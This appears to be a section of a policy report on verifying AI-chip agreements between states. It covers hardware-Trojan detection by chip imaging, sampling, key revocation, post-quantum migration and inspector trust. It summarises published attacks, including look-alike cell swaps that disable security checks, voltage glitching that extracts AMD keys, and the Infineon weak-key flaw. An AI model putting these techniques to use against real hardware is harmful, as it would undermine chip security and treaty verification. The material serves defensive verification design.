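*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual inspection. A laboratory removes the package, then polishes or etches away one layer at a time and photographs each exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope. It compares the pictures with those of a "golden chip", a chip known to be unaltered. Every chip comes from the factory B suspects, so B has no golden chip and must compare the pictures with the layout.

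An electron microscope can show details a few nanometres across, but only at the surface. Electrons do not travel far into the material, as a physicist explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The laboratory therefore has to destroy each layer to see the next, so even a chip that passes the inspection cannot go back into service.

### Four chips with planted changes

The best public test of this method comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), a paper by a German and Belgian team. Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips that Moos had designed for earlier research, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing technology). The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered each chip's layout in ten places instead. Four of these changes imitated a logic cell added where there should be filler, and six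 imitated one cell replaced by another. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

The team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they could see the cells from below, rather than removing the wiring layer by layer. They took several thousand pictures, and software joined them, lined them up with the layout and cut out each cell. To find replacements, the software compared each cell with another that had the same label. To find additions, it looked for vias where the layout showed only filler.

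| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

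The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are few enough for people to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. A clean room and a better microscope would help. One of the researchers, Steffen Becker, told the trade-fair site COMPAMED that such a microscope costs millions of dollars, which is a lot for a university but not for a state.

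The result is encouraging but has two limits. The pictures show only the lowest part of the chip, so B would need more images to find a change made only in the upper wiring. And Moos placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

### Cells that look alike

Three years later, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures to find out whether blurred images or the cells themselves had caused the misses. For each cell type, they combined 50 examples to remove noise and recorded where the vias were. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions, scoring similarity as the share of vias that coincide. In one example, 12 of 16 vias matched, which gives a score of 0.75.

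| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs that score 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

So each chip had cells that do different things but look identical or almost identical. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The researchers showed that swapping two or three such cells was enough to disable the security checks in two processor layouts, which they never manufactured.

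Sharper images would not help much, because the vias are in the same places. Some pairs that score 1 differ slightly in other ways, but it is unclear whether an inspector could use those differences. Exposing the lowest metal layer would separate some look-alikes but probably not the opposites. Even on the 65 nm chip, which had no perfect match, the new method missed about half the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs.

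The method works well for cells that do differ. It found all the changes Moos planted, including the three the first team missed. It also gave fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one, where bright spots in the pictures looked like vias.

Dorschel and colleagues remedied this by telling the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. Their processor became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power, and its timing changed by 0.047%. A dishonest factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but only in place of a cell that looks different, so the pictures would show the swap.

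This safeguard costs very little, and A and B could make it a condition for signing a layout. But it has to happen before manufacture, so it does nothing for chips already in data centres. The researchers also want factories to guarantee a minimum visible difference between any two cells they offer.

Other defences in the layout have had mixed results. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the 7 nm generation in which 23 designers in four teams tried to harden layouts against three attackers. The paper reports that even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

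### Changes in the dopants

Banning look-alike cells works only if the factory uses cells from its normal library. The factory could instead change the transistors' impurities, called dopants. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues used this method to sabotage the random number generator described earlier. The wiring and the shapes of the transistors stay the same, so ordinary pictures of the chip still match the layout. They accepted that a dedicated set-up might reveal the dopants, but thought this impractical for a chip with millions of small transistors.

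A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that such changes are visible. The team took a specially made chip apart down to the contacts, where the transistors meet the wiring. Regions with different dopants appeared lighter or darker under the electron microscope, and the team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. However, this layer can need up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* also reports visible differences in doping on a commercial Opteron processor, over an area about 0.8 mm square.

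These results weaken Cankaya's case for never trusting an inspected chip, which relies partly on dopant Trojans, because they show that such changes can be seen. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good dopant images of an entire chip would be costly and difficult. Sugawara and colleagues also distinguished types of dopant, which is easier than detecting that a transistor has slightly less of the correct dopant.

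Electrical measurements are a poor substitute. A laboratory can compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a golden chip, but Becker and colleagues say such comparisons typically miss Trojans smaller than about a ten-thousandth of the design. A ten-thousandth of an H100's 80 billion transistors is 8 million.

### How many chips to sample

Since inspection destroys the chip, B can examine only a sample. By the formula given earlier, a random sample of *n* chips misses every altered one with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 95% confidence of finding at least one, B needs

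(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

With *f* = 1%, this gives 298.1, so B needs 299 chips. The number rises quickly as the altered chips become rarer:

| Altered chips | Number in a stock of 100,000 | Samples for 95% confidence | Chance that 299 samples include one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 26% |
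| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | 3% |

(The formula assumes that the stock is much larger than the sample. For ten altered chips in exactly 100,000, B would need about 25,900.)

As before, these numbers hold only if inspection always reveals an alteration, and it could miss look-alike cells. If the factory used the same look-alike cell every time, B could take apart the whole stock and find nothing.

A few targeted chips will therefore usually escape detection. This matters little if A needs altered chips to hide computing power, because ten would hide too little to be worth much, and altering enough to matter would make them easy to find. But A also worries about spying by a hostile vendor, which might need only one altered chip in the right server. A sample of 299 from 100,000 would include that chip only 0.3% of the time.

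Altering only a few chips is less convenient for the attacker because a factory normally prints every chip on a silicon wafer from the same masks, and a wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100. If the chips from one altered wafer were mixed into a stock of 100,000, B would have about a 16% chance of finding at least one of them with 299 samples. If the masks for the whole production run are altered, every chip has the change, and one good inspection is enough to find it.

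The formula works only if every chip in A's data centres is equally likely to be sampled. If the factory sent all its altered chips there, a sample bought on the open market would contain none of them, however large it was. As with enclosures, B therefore has to choose at random from the chips installed in A's racks, and A must have no chance to swap a chosen chip before it reaches the laboratory.

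### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

At $40,000 each, 299 chips would cost about $12 million. A state can afford that, but microscope time is a much bigger obstacle.

An H100 has an area of 814 mm², almost 850 times that of the 28 nm chip. At Puschner and colleagues' speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image its lowest layer, and a sample of 299 would take more than 1,000 microscope-years. A state could buy many microscopes, and some models scan with dozens of beams at once. However, the H100 is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nm, so its smaller features must be imaged at higher resolution, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels for the same area.

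The number of false alarms would also grow. The 28 nm chip had 360 among about 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would have about 245,000. B could dismiss many of them by comparing chips, because dust is unlikely to land on the same cell in two chips. But if only 1% of chips are altered, the Trojan may also appear in only one chip in the sample.

Preparing the chip also gets harder. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Project SyPASS*, a German effort to compare security chips with their design data, names structures and layers less than 10 nm thick as a particular challenge. Polishing slightly too far removes the layer the laboratory wanted to photograph.

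It is also uncertain how closely different cells on newer chips resemble one another. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alikes will become more common as features shrink, though they base this on a single 28 nm library. They are optimistic that their method will still work if the vias remain distinct. Commercial laboratories already photograph parts of the most advanced chips for customers studying a competitor's product. Checking every cell is a much larger job, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it for a leading AI chip.

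### Examining only the security block

B could save most of this work by checking only the part of the chip that measures firmware and signs reports. If that part had about the same area as the 28 nm chip and took as long to photograph, ten microscopes could photograph it on 299 chips in about 45 days.

That would leave the rest of the chip unchecked. An altered circuit elsewhere might read the block's secret or load firmware that the block hasn't measured, as with the decoy root of trust that Baker and colleagues describe. B would have to trace every wire that enters or leaves the block, including through the upper layers, and some of those wires run far across the chip.

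A separate security chip on an older process, like the guarantee processor, avoids part of this problem because B can photograph all of it. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang argues in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that a 22 or 28 nm chip can run at a billion cycles a second, which is fast enough to store and use secret keys. He has since designed a mostly open 22 nm security chip, which he presents in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*.

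For B, an even older process might be better, because the first team found every planted change at 40, 65 and 90 nm. The AI chip would still have to give the security chip an accurate report of what it was running, so B could not ignore the AI chip altogether.

### What the vendor would have to reveal

Comparing a chip with its layout requires the layout, which is among a vendor's most valuable secrets. The cell library usually belongs to the factory, which also has confidential information to protect.

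The inspection may not need the complete design, however. The software Puschner and colleagues used reads each cell's position and label from the layout file and compares cells with others on the same chip instead of with the factory's drawings. They were able to publish their pictures alongside reduced versions of the design files. A vendor might similarly give B a list of cells and their positions without the wiring. B could then detect added and replaced cells, but could not check the wires or confirm that the layout matched the source code.

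Someone with good images of every layer can work out much of the circuit, so letting B photograph whole chips also lets B study the design. A rival state that can obtain the chip can already take it apart in secret, but permission to photograph it would still save the rival a great deal of work. A vendor would therefore have good reason to offer only the security block for imaging, or a separate chip with a published design.

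### Imaging without destroying the chip

If B could see inside a chip without damaging it, it could check every chip and put each one back into service. Targeted chips would then not escape inspection. X-rays and infrared light both pass through silicon, but neither is yet enough for a complete check.

X-rays give the finest pictures. In ptychography, a machine moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and records how the sample scatters the beam at each one. A computer then reconstructs the inside of the sample in three dimensions. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports images of a commercial 7 nm chip at 4 nm resolution, good enough to show individual transistors.

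But the sample was a sliver less than 5 micrometres across, which the researchers had cut out of the chip. They scanned it with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. At the reported speed, 40 hours of scanning covers roughly 130 cubic micrometres, so scanning a slice of an H100 one micrometre thick would take nearly 29,000 years.

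An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one. That would cut the time needed for an H100 to about 720 years, and for a 1 mm² security block to about 11 months. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues from the same team accept that such methods are too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale. They are working on faster data collection. Their institute has also developed a version for flat samples that doesn't require cutting out a sliver, and used it on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of about 19 nm. X-rays would probably not reveal a change in dopants, because these impurities barely affect the density of the silicon.

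Smaller machines are improving too. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray scanner built around an ordinary electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scanner imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the team's previous detector. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nm, which is fine enough for that chip's wires but far too coarse for a modern AI chip. The researchers first had to grind the chip down to a thickness of a few micrometres, so B could not have used it again.

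Infrared imaging is much faster and cheaper. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 nm, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the inside of a chip through its back while the chip is mounted on its circuit board. Huang (2023) introduced this method, and his automated machine now scans a whole chip in minutes. At five minutes each, one machine could scan 100,000 small security chips in about a year.

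The long wavelength limits the detail in the pictures. On a 130 nm chip, Huang expects to be able to count the individual cells. On a 22 nm chip, a cell may be only a few pixels wide, and he can bound the amount of extra logic only to within a couple of dozen storage elements. After examining the memory of his own 22 nm chip, he concluded in bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) that nobody could hide a block of several kilobytes from such a scan, though a factory willing to customise the memory might hide a few dozen bytes. That is enough for a copy of a secret key, but the factory would also have to hide the circuitry that used it.

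A camera like this cannot tell a buffer from an inverter, so Huang combines it with electrical tests, in which the chip's test circuits feed in patterns of bits and read out the results. Simply swapping two cells would make the results wrong. An attacker can add logic that gives the right answers during a test, but that logic takes up space, and the infrared picture limits how much could go unnoticed. Together, the two checks can show only that the chip probably matches its design. On the newest processes, designers would need tests demanding enough that cheating them takes hundreds of extra gates.

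Vendors would have to cooperate. They normally keep the test patterns secret and often disable the test circuits before sale, because someone could use the circuits to read out keys. Huang suggests letting the user run the tests and then disable the circuits permanently. In an AI agreement, inspectors could do this just before the chip generated its key. The back of the chip should also be polished and remain accessible, which is difficult for an AI chip under a cooling plate but easy enough for a small security chip.

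For such a chip, B could scan every installed chip with infrared light and send a random sample to the electron microscope. The infrared scan would catch large additions, even in a single targeted chip, and the microscope would be used to look for swapped cells and altered dopants. An attacker would then need a change small enough to escape the infrared scan and the electrical tests, and either rare enough to miss the sample or invisible under the microscope.

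## Recovering when keys are compromised

Even a chip that matches its design can lose its key later, through a firmware bug, a physical attack or a mathematical discovery. B then has to revoke the key, meaning that it stops accepting the key's signatures, and A will want new keys for its chips. How much they have to replace depends on what has failed:

| What fails | What it affects | What to revoke | What can be saved |
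| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One device key | One chip | That chip's certificate and register entry | Every other chip |
| A chip model or firmware version | Every chip with the flaw | Every key the flaw could have exposed | The chips, if an update closes the flaw and their device secrets did not leak |
| A firmware signing key | Every chip that accepts it | The signing key, inside each chip | Chips that never ran false firmware |
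| A certificate authority's key | Every certificate it could have signed | The authority's own certificate | Genuine device keys, if B has its own record of them |
| The signature algorithm | Every certificate, report and update that relies on it | All keys of that type | Device secrets and hashes |

After the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers stopped trusting any of the company's certificates, including the genuine ones. A treaty body with a register of device keys could avoid this by continuing to accept keys that inspectors had recorded before a theft.

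### Lists and status checks

An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but some AI chips have certificates that last until the year 9999. B therefore has to find out which keys have been compromised. A revocation list is a file, signed by the certificate authority, that contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates and the date of the next issue. B downloads the whole list, so the authority does not learn which chips B is checking. A list of 100,000 revoked certificates would take up only a few megabytes.

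An online status check, like Nvidia's, may be more up to date than a published list, but it reveals to the service's operator which chip B is asking about. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, closed its online status service in 2025, partly to protect privacy, and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates.

Neither method helps until someone discovers the theft. A weekly list gives the thief up to seven extra days, which hardly matters if the theft went unnoticed for eight months.

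Firmware signing keys need a different method because the chip, rather than B, checks them. When a chip starts, it has no trustworthy clock and often no network connection, so it can't consult a list of revoked keys. The vendor instead has to supply an update that changes fuses in each chip, and A can decline to install it.

Revoking a signing key can also stop genuine products from working. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. The leaked files included two certificates for signing Windows drivers, along with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that older hardware would keep working. Within days, criminals were using them to pass off malware as Nvidia software. Blocking the certificates would also have blocked genuine Nvidia drivers.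 These keys were not used for attestation, but a vendor would face the same trade-off if someone stole the key it uses to sign firmware for AI chips.

### Keys tied to a firmware version

AMD's first EPYC server processors had keys that outlived the fix for the flaw that exposed them. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the attestation keys of three processors through a firmware flaw. AMD repaired the firmware, but anyone who controlled the machine could reinstall the old version and extract the key again. A stolen key also stayed valid for the processor's whole life, because it depended only on a secret in the chip's fuses:

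key = KDF(chip secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns a secret into a key. AMD told the researchers that it could make the processors reject the old firmware by switching them to a different signing key. The researchers checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so.

They proposed including the firmware version in the formula, and AMD's later system, SEV-SNP, does this. Each version *n* has its own secret, and the secrets form a chain:

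*s*ₙ₋₁ = H(*s*ₙ)

keyₙ = KDF(*s*ₙ)

The chip starts from the secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the secret for the firmware version it is about to run. Firmware can therefore compute the secrets of older versions from its own, but not those of newer ones, because nobody can reverse the hash. AMD repeats this process for several firmware components, each with its own version number.

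Suppose the highest version were 5, and version 3 had a flaw that leaked its secret:

| Version | Its secret | After *s*₃ leaks | After *s*₅ leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | H(H(H(*s*₅))) | The thief can compute it | The thief can compute it |
| 3 | H(H(*s*₅)) | The thief has it | The thief can compute it |
| 4 | H(*s*₅) | Safe | The thief can compute it |
| 5 | *s*₅ | Safe | The thief has it |

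If version 4 fixes the flaw, the chip gets a key that the thief cannot compute. B then has to reject reports from version 3 and earlier. Buhren and colleagues suggest that AMD's key server could also refuse to certify keys for flawed versions. But if the thief has *s*₅, no update will help, because the thief can use the same formula to compute the key for any version the vendor releases.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) briefly lowered the voltage of AMD processors at startup, which occasionally made them accept firmware signed with the researchers' own key. On a processor with the new scheme, they labelled their firmware as version 255, so the chip gave it the secret at the top of the chain. From that secret they could compute the processor's keys for every firmware version, then use those keys anywhere without going back to the machine. The equipment cost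 about $42, and once tuned, the attack took between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor.

A thief with AMD's firmware signing key would not need to lower the chip's voltage, because the chip would accept a false program labelled version 255 as genuine. DICE does not have this weakness because it uses a hash of the code instead of a version number.

Intel also ties its attestation keys to version numbers. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that could extract these keys. Intel responded with microcode updates that gave processors new keys, and it marked the older versions as out of date. This recovery works only if the update fixes the vulnerability. It does not help against TEE.fail, the attack by Chuang and colleagues, which works on fully updated processors.

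### A flaw in the key generator

An update also can't fix a key that was weak from the start. In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys since at least 2012. The chips were in identity cards, laptops and other devices, and many had passed official security certification.

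An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are random. This left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the primes from *N*. The researchers estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take at most about 97 days on one processor core, at a cost of $40 to $80. A 2,048-bit key would take up to about 140 years, but an attacker could rent many cores at once for $20,000 to $40,000.

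Anyone could recognise the weak keys without breaking them. For example, 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and any power of it leaves 1 or 10. Infineon's primes therefore left 1 or 10, and so did their product *N*. An ordinary *N* can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so one in five passes this test by chance. The researchers repeated the test with enough other small primes to make an accidental match practically impossible. With a register of public keys, B could run a test like this on 100,000 chips in minutes, but only after somebody had discovered the pattern.

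Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the flaw. In November 2017 it suspended their certificates and gave the cards elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. Many people were able to update their cards at home because the cards already supported elliptic-curve cryptography and had separate keys for managing updates. An AI chip with only one algorithm and one secret would have neither advantage.

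### When the signature algorithm fails

A factoring result in September 2026 gave states more reason to plan for the failure of an entire algorithm. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two primes that multiply to give the public modulus. Weis published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026).

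By the standard estimate for the best public method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, which 100,000 AI chips could in principle do in just over three days. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size of the root key for AMD's first EPYC processors, takes about 35 billion times as much. Ordinary computers still cannot break keys of that size, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also concludes.

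A better method would change these numbers, and one may already exist for some algorithms. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Post-quantum algorithms rely on different mathematics, chosen to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the new weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

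*NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Google did not explain why, but the change may hint at a weakness in P-256. AMD's and Nvidia's attestation keys use a larger curve, P-384, and nothing public shows whether it has such a weakness.

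If someone could compute elliptic-curve private keys from public ones, they could forge signatures from every chip in B's register. The device secrets would remain safe, because an attacker who has a signing key still cannot reverse the one-way function that produced it. New firmware could use the same secret to derive a post-quantum key. But B could not tell whose key it was, because the chip could authenticate it only by signing with the old key, and the attacker could forge that signature. The states should therefore record a post-quantum public key for each chip while the old signatures can still be trusted.

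Firmware updates are a harder problem because the program that checks their signatures is in the chip's permanent startup code, which nobody can change after manufacture. If that program recognises only elliptic-curve signatures and attackers learn to forge them, the chip will accept forged firmware for the rest of its life. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency has warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could "require costly hardware replacement". DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A US executive order sets a 2031 deadline for post-quantum signatures on the most important systems, and many AI chips bought in 2026 could still be running then.

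The newer version of Caliptra includes circuits for ML-DSA, the US government's main post-quantum signature standard. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. If 100,000 chips each sent B one report a day, the signatures would total about 460 megabytes a day, which is easy to handle.

The new algorithms could fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. The company later published theoretical weaknesses in ML-DSA. Johnson writes that exploiting them would almost certainly require a quantum computer and an almost unimaginable amount of computing. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Johnson also reports that every round of NIST's evaluation has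 eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws.

So it seems wise to build in two algorithms based on different mathematics. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility, the ability to switch algorithms, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. Signatures based only on hash functions would be a good choice for firmware, because B already relies on hashes for its reference values. Some of these schemes limit how many times each key can sign, but vendors release few firmware updates.

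### One stolen key among 100,000 chips

Suppose A has 100,000 chips in a treaty register, and a defector gives B a file that seems to contain the private key of one of them. Without revealing the key, B can prove it is genuine by signing a random message chosen by A and several neutral states. Properly designed chips use their attestation keys only for reports in a fixed format, so the signature could not have come from the chip. Buhren and colleagues similarly proved they had stolen keys by signing the title of their paper.

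The treaty body removes the chip from the register, and A installs a registered spare. Only 0.001% of A's chips are affected, so B has lost very little evidence. It is more important to find out how the key leaked:

- If someone opened the chip, B can look for damage on a random sample of the others, such as the 299 chips suggested earlier for finding altered circuits.
- If a firmware flaw exposed only the key for one version, all 100,000 chips need an update, but inspectors may not have to visit any of them.
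- If the factory kept copies of the device secrets, B should suspect every chip from that factory.

The discovery also suggests that there are more stolen keys. If B had a 1% chance of learning about any particular stolen key, B would expect to find about one for every 100 that A stole.

B is unlikely to notice a copied key from the signatures alone, but a counter that goes up with every report might reveal it. Websites use such counters to detect copied USB security keys. If the last report was numbered 8,412 but inspectors who connected directly to the chip found its counter at 8,390, another machine must have signed 22 reports. A could hide this by making the real chip sign 22 useless reports before the visit, so the inspectors would have to arrive without warning. B could also compare the data centre's power use with the reported work.

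The theft would also make some old reports doubtful, because B knows when it received each one but rarely knows when the thief copied the key. If inspectors last had good evidence on 1 March that the key was safe, and B learned of the theft on 1 November, the chip's daily reports from those 245 days are all doubtful. If the factory copied the secret, every report the chip has ever sent is doubtful.

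Reports that B received before the theft remain good evidence. However, B should not accept older records that A first provides after the theft, such as a log of last year's workloads, because A could have signed them recently with a false date. To guard against this, A could regularly send B a hash of its logs, which would fix their contents without revealing them. The hashes would also protect old records if the signature algorithm were broken.

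### Who may order a revocation

Letting one state revoke keys on its own is most dangerous if chips stop working when they lose their certificates. That state could then shut down all of another state's AI data centres by claiming that their keys had leaked. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

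Revocation would be safer if it affected only what B believes. B can always disregard a chip's signatures while the chip keeps running. But A would still suffer if the agreement treated unverified chips as violations, so B should have to give evidence, such as a signature made with the stolen key. The treaty body could also let B suspend up to 1,000 chips at once on its own authority, for at most 30 days, and require approval from neutral states for larger suspensions.

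A claim that a whole algorithm has failed would be harder to judge. American companies and the US government know of unpublished weaknesses. If the US demanded new keys for every Chinese chip because of a secret mathematical result, China could suspect a pretext. But if the US kept quiet, China might go on accepting signatures that the US could forge. The US could prove its claim without revealing the method. China would create a new key pair and send only the public key, along with a message of its choice, and the US would return a valid signature on that message. However, nobody can force a state to admit that it can forge signatures.

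B might also cause the leak it complains about, by having its spies steal the vendor's certificate authority key and publish it. Every verifier that relied on the vendor's certificates would then have to reject A's chips along with the false ones. The register would limit the damage, since B would have no excuse for rejecting keys that its own inspectors had recorded.

A could also abuse revocation by leaking its own keys, blaming a thief, and then running 100,000 chips without valid attestation while it waited for replacements. The agreement should therefore require A to switch off the affected chips, or let inspectors monitor them by other means, until the chips have new keys.

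### Why new keys need physical custody

A chip cannot safely replace a stolen key by generating a new one and signing it with the old one, because the thief can do the same. B would receive two new public keys, each with a valid signature from the old key, and could not tell which came from the chip. If A is the thief, B would receive only the false key.

B therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the old key, and the only reliable way to get it is to give inspectors physical access to the chip. They would disconnect it from A's network, install approved firmware, have it generate a new secret, and record the new public key, taking the same precautions as when a factory first gives a chip its key. They should also check that the chip has not been opened, since a hidden probe could copy the new secret too.

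The chip also needs somewhere to store the new secret. Encrypting the new secret with the old one would not protect it from a thief who has the old one, so vendors should include several sets of spare fuses to hold new secrets. Without them, A will have to replace the chip.

If all 100,000 device secrets had leaked and each chip took half an hour, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about three months for 100 inspectors. Replacing the chips at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. If the leak came from a hardware flaw, A might have to replace the chips even if they had spare fuses, because whoever stole the first set of secrets could steal the second in the same way.

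## Inspectors and the equipment they bring

B would depend on inspectors at almost every stage. They would watch chips make their keys, approve repairs to enclosures, choose chips for the laboratory and supervise the switch to new keys after a leak. No certificate shows that an inspector did these jobs honestly, so inspectors are also a root of trust. A has to worry about them too, because they let a rival see inside its data centres and bring instruments into them.

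### What a visit can establish

Inspections could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whereas chips that report their own location probably need better security first. Inspectors can answer several useful questions without believing anything an AI chip reports:

| Question | What inspectors can do | What could still fool them |
| --- | --- | --- |
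| How many chips are here? | Count the racks and open a random sample of them | Chips that A moves between halls during the count |
| Has anyone swapped a chip? | Compare tags and seals with earlier photographs | A good copy of the tag or seal |
| How are the chips connected? | Trace the cables and compare them with an agreed plan | A connection hidden inside a device |
| Who has handled the equipment? | Guard the entrances and accompany technicians | A guard who works for A |

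If A had 100,000 chips in racks of 72, two inspectors working together would need about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to count them at five minutes per rack. They would have to seal each hall as they finished it, or A could move counted racks into the next one to be counted again.

Tags help only if A can't copy them. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment tried tags with random patterns because it believed a skilled counterfeiter could copy any commercial tag. People who compared photographs of the tags by eye did better than software, which could make mistakes when the lighting changed.

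Cankaya would have B continuously monitor the entrances, the perimeter and the cables of its own equipment, and inspect seals and simple electrical components at random. B would also install sensors that detect unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers and send out only an alarm.

Inspectors cannot learn from a visit what the chips computed last week, whether someone at the factory copied a key, or whether A has an undeclared data centre. Interviews with employees might reveal some of this, if they are willing to risk talking. Most of the inspectors' own tools, including cameras, also contain chips. If B makes these chips, A may suspect that B is using them to spy, while B may suspect that A has rigged any chips A makes to give false readings.

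### Letting each side take devices apart

Random selection eases both suspicions. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, suggest that inspectors bring several copies of an instrument and let the host take apart all but two. The two sides then use the remaining two interchangeably.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection at

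*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45, or about 2%. That is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies to an inspector who has altered exactly two. An inspector who altered only one would succeed more often, because that copy survives with probability 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies. One altered copy may be enough for spying. To reduce that risk to 1%, the inspectors would have to bring 200 copies, or 100 if the host chose at the last moment which survivor to use and then used it only once.

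Random selection can also protect the inspectors. If A supplies the instruments, B's inspectors can pick some at random and take them home to examine. They must do this before the measurement, because A won't let a device leave after it has been exposed to secret information. The devices chosen for use must then stay where neither side can alter them. An American study in 1997 proposed keeping secret reference data in a store with two locks, so that neither side could open it alone. The same arrangement would work for instruments.

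Builders can also buy parts at random. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that American laboratories built a warhead-measuring system between 2005 and 2008 from commercial parts selected at random and bought "blind". A supplier who doesn't know which part will end up in a treaty instrument would have to sabotage a large share of its stock.

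All of this assumes that the side taking a device apart would recognise a malicious change. Recognising one in a modern chip is the same problem B has with A's AI chips.

### The information barrier

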